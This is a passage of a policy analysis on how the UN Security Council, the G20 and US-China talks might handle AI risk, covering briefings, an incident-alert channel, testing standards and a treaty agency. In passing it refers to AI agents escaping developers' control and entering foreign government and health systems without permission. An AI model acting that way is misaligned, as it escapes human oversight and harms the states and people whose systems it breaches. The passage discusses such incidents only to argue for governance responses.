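Some of the governments in between had more practical concerns. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money that poorer countries need to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. Even if the Council never meets on AI again, a forum open to all states can lose its value when many of them cannot afford to send experts.

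The full General Assembly was due to take up the draft in December 2026. The same states vote there, so the Assembly will probably approve it by a similar margin unless the sponsors change the text.

### Five gaps and the case for adapting what exists

*Aware but Unwired*, which the Center on International Cooperation published two weeks before the September meeting, makes the most detailed case that the Council discusses AI without being equipped to deal with it. Its title refers to this contrast. The Center identifies five gaps:

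- The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on the risks of AI.
- Members do not consistently consider AI when they deal with particular countries.
- Existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible when AI causes harm.
- Members have not worked out when AI could amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39.
- The Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation, peacekeeping and the monitoring of sanctions.

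The Center wrote mainly about AI in armed conflict, so some of these gaps matter little for loss of control. Better use of AI in the Council's peacekeeping, for example, would give no protection against an escaped agent. The second gap matters when armies use AI to choose targets in war, but it has little bearing on frontier developers in the United States and China. The gaps in expertise, responsibility and the meaning of Article 39 apply directly to both armed conflict and loss of control.

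The Center recommends adapting existing tools because it thinks the permanent members would not agree on a new Council body or a separate agenda item for AI. It wants regular briefings, attention to AI in the analysis of each conflict, and stronger use of the Council's expert mechanisms to monitor violations that technology makes possible. It also wants members to clarify how AI bears on threats to the peace.

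This is sensible advice for 2027. Most of it needs no resolution, and the informal expert group that met in November could begin on the first gap at once. A group like this could also work through hypothetical cases in advance. For instance, members might ask what they would need to know within 24 hours if an unidentified agent entered several countries' hospital systems, and which government or company could tell them.

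Adapting the existing tools can only help so much, though, because they still depend on the permanent members' consent. The panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea did the kind of technical work the Center wants more of, until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2024. Better use of current tools would help members understand an AI emergency but would not give them new power to act.

### Regular briefings by the Scientific Panel

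The simplest way to build on the September meeting would be for the Scientific Panel to brief the Council every year. The Council can already invite the panel's co-chairs under Rule 39, and no permanent member can veto the invitation.

Bengio co-chairs the panel and has briefed the Council twice, but he also argues for policies such as licences. A regular panel briefing would be more useful if it set out what scientists from many countries agree on, where they disagree and what has changed since the year before. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council in November that the panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from", according to Xinhua. Governments that share evidence would spend less time arguing over whether an incident happened, though they may still disagree about rules.

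Such briefings would also make members less dependent on companies. At the Council in November, Frederick Humphries of Microsoft said that the median time from the discovery of a security weakness to a working attack is now within 24 hours, EconoTimes reported. Diplomats can't easily tell how a company measured such a figure or which cases it left out, but independent scientists could explain both.

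The panel would be too slow for an emergency. Its brief on AI agents came out about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, which is quick for a scientific body but would be far too late to stop a spreading system. Its civilian mandate would also limit it. Governments that guard the Assembly's mandates, as Mexico did in the Second Committee, could object if the panel seemed to be working for the Council. To reduce that risk, the panel could give the Council the same findings it gives everyone else and take no instructions from it.

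The habit would still depend on a willing Council president each year. Elected members solved a similar problem on climate change by making joint pledges that outlasted their terms, and they could do the same on AI. Slovenia asked in 2025 for regular AI briefings from the Secretary-General, so the idea already has some support, although Slovenia has since left the Council.

### A warning channel between Washington and Beijing

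States made more practical progress on incident notification outside the Council. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The proposal did not cover American export controls on advanced chips, one of the main disputes between the two countries. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first dialogue on AI within the existing trade talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

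By 26 September the two governments had agreed to set up the channel, after a three-day summit in Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text is almost identical but refers to AI. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such steps could keep problems from escalating.

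The Council's meeting did not lead to this agreement, since the American proposal came three days earlier. The summer's incidents probably led to both. The agreement is still relevant to the Council because the United States accepted that another government may need to know when a model causes a serious incident. The United States rejects global governance, but it evidently doesn't consider every international arrangement on AI to be global governance.

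In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the U.S.-China channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who pointed to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. He warned that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

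The threshold is the hardest of these to settle. If it is too low, officials may miss an important alert among many about minor test failures, and if it is too high, the warning may come only after the other country has noticed the damage and drawn its own conclusions. A useful rule might require an alert whenever an agent enters another country's government or infrastructure systems without permission, even if it does no visible harm. That rule would have covered the OpenAI agent that reached Australia's health statistics.

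Each government also has a reason to stay silent, because by issuing an alert it would disclose to a rival that one of its developers had lost control of an AI system, and perhaps how. Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. An official who thinks this way may hesitate to describe an American failure to Beijing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could slow cooperation.

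Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology. China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

Even a channel that worked well would not warn Australia or any other third country about a breach of its systems. A useful model for a wider arrangement is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a state to notify other countries if radiation from an accident may reach them. An AI version would be harder to write, because a government may not know where an escaped agent has gone, but the duty could begin as soon as the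 developer identifies a victim abroad.

The Council could help without writing that treaty. Members could encourage every government to name a contact point for AI incidents, as states have done for cyber operations. A government that suffers a breach can also write to the Council under Article 35, which would put the facts on record even if the Council did not meet.

### Standards through the Global Dialogue and the G20

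Altman and Amodei both asked the Council for common standards, and the next attempt to write some will take place elsewhere. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He proposed four guardrails:

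- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public in fields such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of those who would misuse it.

Most of this resembles what Bengio, Altman and Amodei asked for in September. Burnham went further than many leaders in describing the danger. He said AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, was to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

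The G20 suits this work in some ways. Its members include all five permanent members of the Council and other large economies such as India, Japan and Brazil, and their leaders attend in person. Its declarations are not legally binding, so a government can accept a standard there without first settling whether the UN may impose one. But the group works by consensus, so the United States could block a sentence in the compact as easily as it could veto a resolution. Trump had repeated his opposition to global AI rules 11 days before Burnham spoke.

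Britain may get further if it starts with how to test models. To compare two test results, governments need to know which tasks each model was given, what tools it had and how many tries it got. They could agree on these details without agreeing on when a model is too dangerous to release. The United States had shown some interest, since Bessent expected to exchange testing methods with China. Xi had called in July for shared technical standards, according to EconoTimes. A common test would also give any later licence or treaty something definite to refer to, which an AI version of Resolution 1540 would need.

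Guterres instead wants governments to agree on baselines through the Global Dialogue, where every country has a voice. He told the Council in November that the companies that build AI must be held accountable, and compared them with the makers of aircraft and medicines, Xinhua reported. The dialogue has a broader membership than the G20 but is less able to persuade the governments of the countries where the main developers are based. It may also move slowly if its members are still arguing over Russia's draft.

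The G20 and the Global Dialogue could complement each other if the G20 worked out technical details and then brought the Dialogue a draft that states could still change. Resolution 1540 shows the danger of consulting too late, because its sponsors had settled the basic design before most governments could comment. Burnham's offer to share the institute's expertise with other countries would help, because a government that can test a model itself has more to contribute to a discussion of standards.

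Britain will also preside over the Council in April 2027. It could use a Council meeting that month to explain the draft standards to governments outside the G20. This would be more modest than seeking a Council text and would give the United States less to oppose.

### An agency or treaty that refers breaches to the Council

The most ambitious route would give the Council a permanent role in enforcing AI rules. In 2023 Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Mozambique suggested a treaty if evidence of an existential risk emerged. In 2026 Barrot asked for a global mechanism to govern AI. None of them told the Council exactly how such a body would refer breaches to it, but the atomic agency's procedure is one possible model.

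States would first agree in a treaty on which AI systems need a licence and what safeguards their developers must have. Each government would license the developers on its territory, and the agency's inspectors would check their computing records, safety tests and incident reports. If a government refused access or ignored a serious breach, the inspectors would tell the agency's board, which would set a deadline and, if nothing changed, refer the case to the Council. The Council could then find a threat to the peace and order other states to stop supplying chips or computing services.

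The threat to cut off chips might work fairly well against a smaller country that tried to attract developers with loose rules, since such a country would probably depend on foreign suppliers. The United States and China could still veto the last step if it were directed at them.

A treaty can also allow states to bring cases that the Council has no realistic way to settle. Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, a state that suspects a breach can complain to the Council. Russia did so in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukraine, which both denied. The Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions. The convention had no inspectors whose findings Council members could consult, so they judged the complaint largely by whom they trusted. An AI treaty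 with a referral clause but no inspections would invite similar accusations, especially as an AI model is much easier to hide than a laboratory.

A treaty could avoid some Security Council vetoes by letting an AI agency impose its own penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board, on which no permanent member of the Council has a veto, can suspend technical assistance to a state that breaks the rules and ask for the return of materials. An AI agency might likewise suspend a country's access to shared models, safety research or chips. This would move some decisions out of the Council, whereas Baruch tried to remove the veto from the Council's own decisions.

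Restricting access to chips would be the strongest of those penalties and probably the hardest to obtain. The United States already uses export controls on advanced chips against China, and AsiaOne reported that it took steps to tighten them in the week of the Shenzhen summit. To allow this penalty, it would have to let an international board decide, in some cases, who may buy the chips, but it kept those controls out of the incident proposal it made to China in September.
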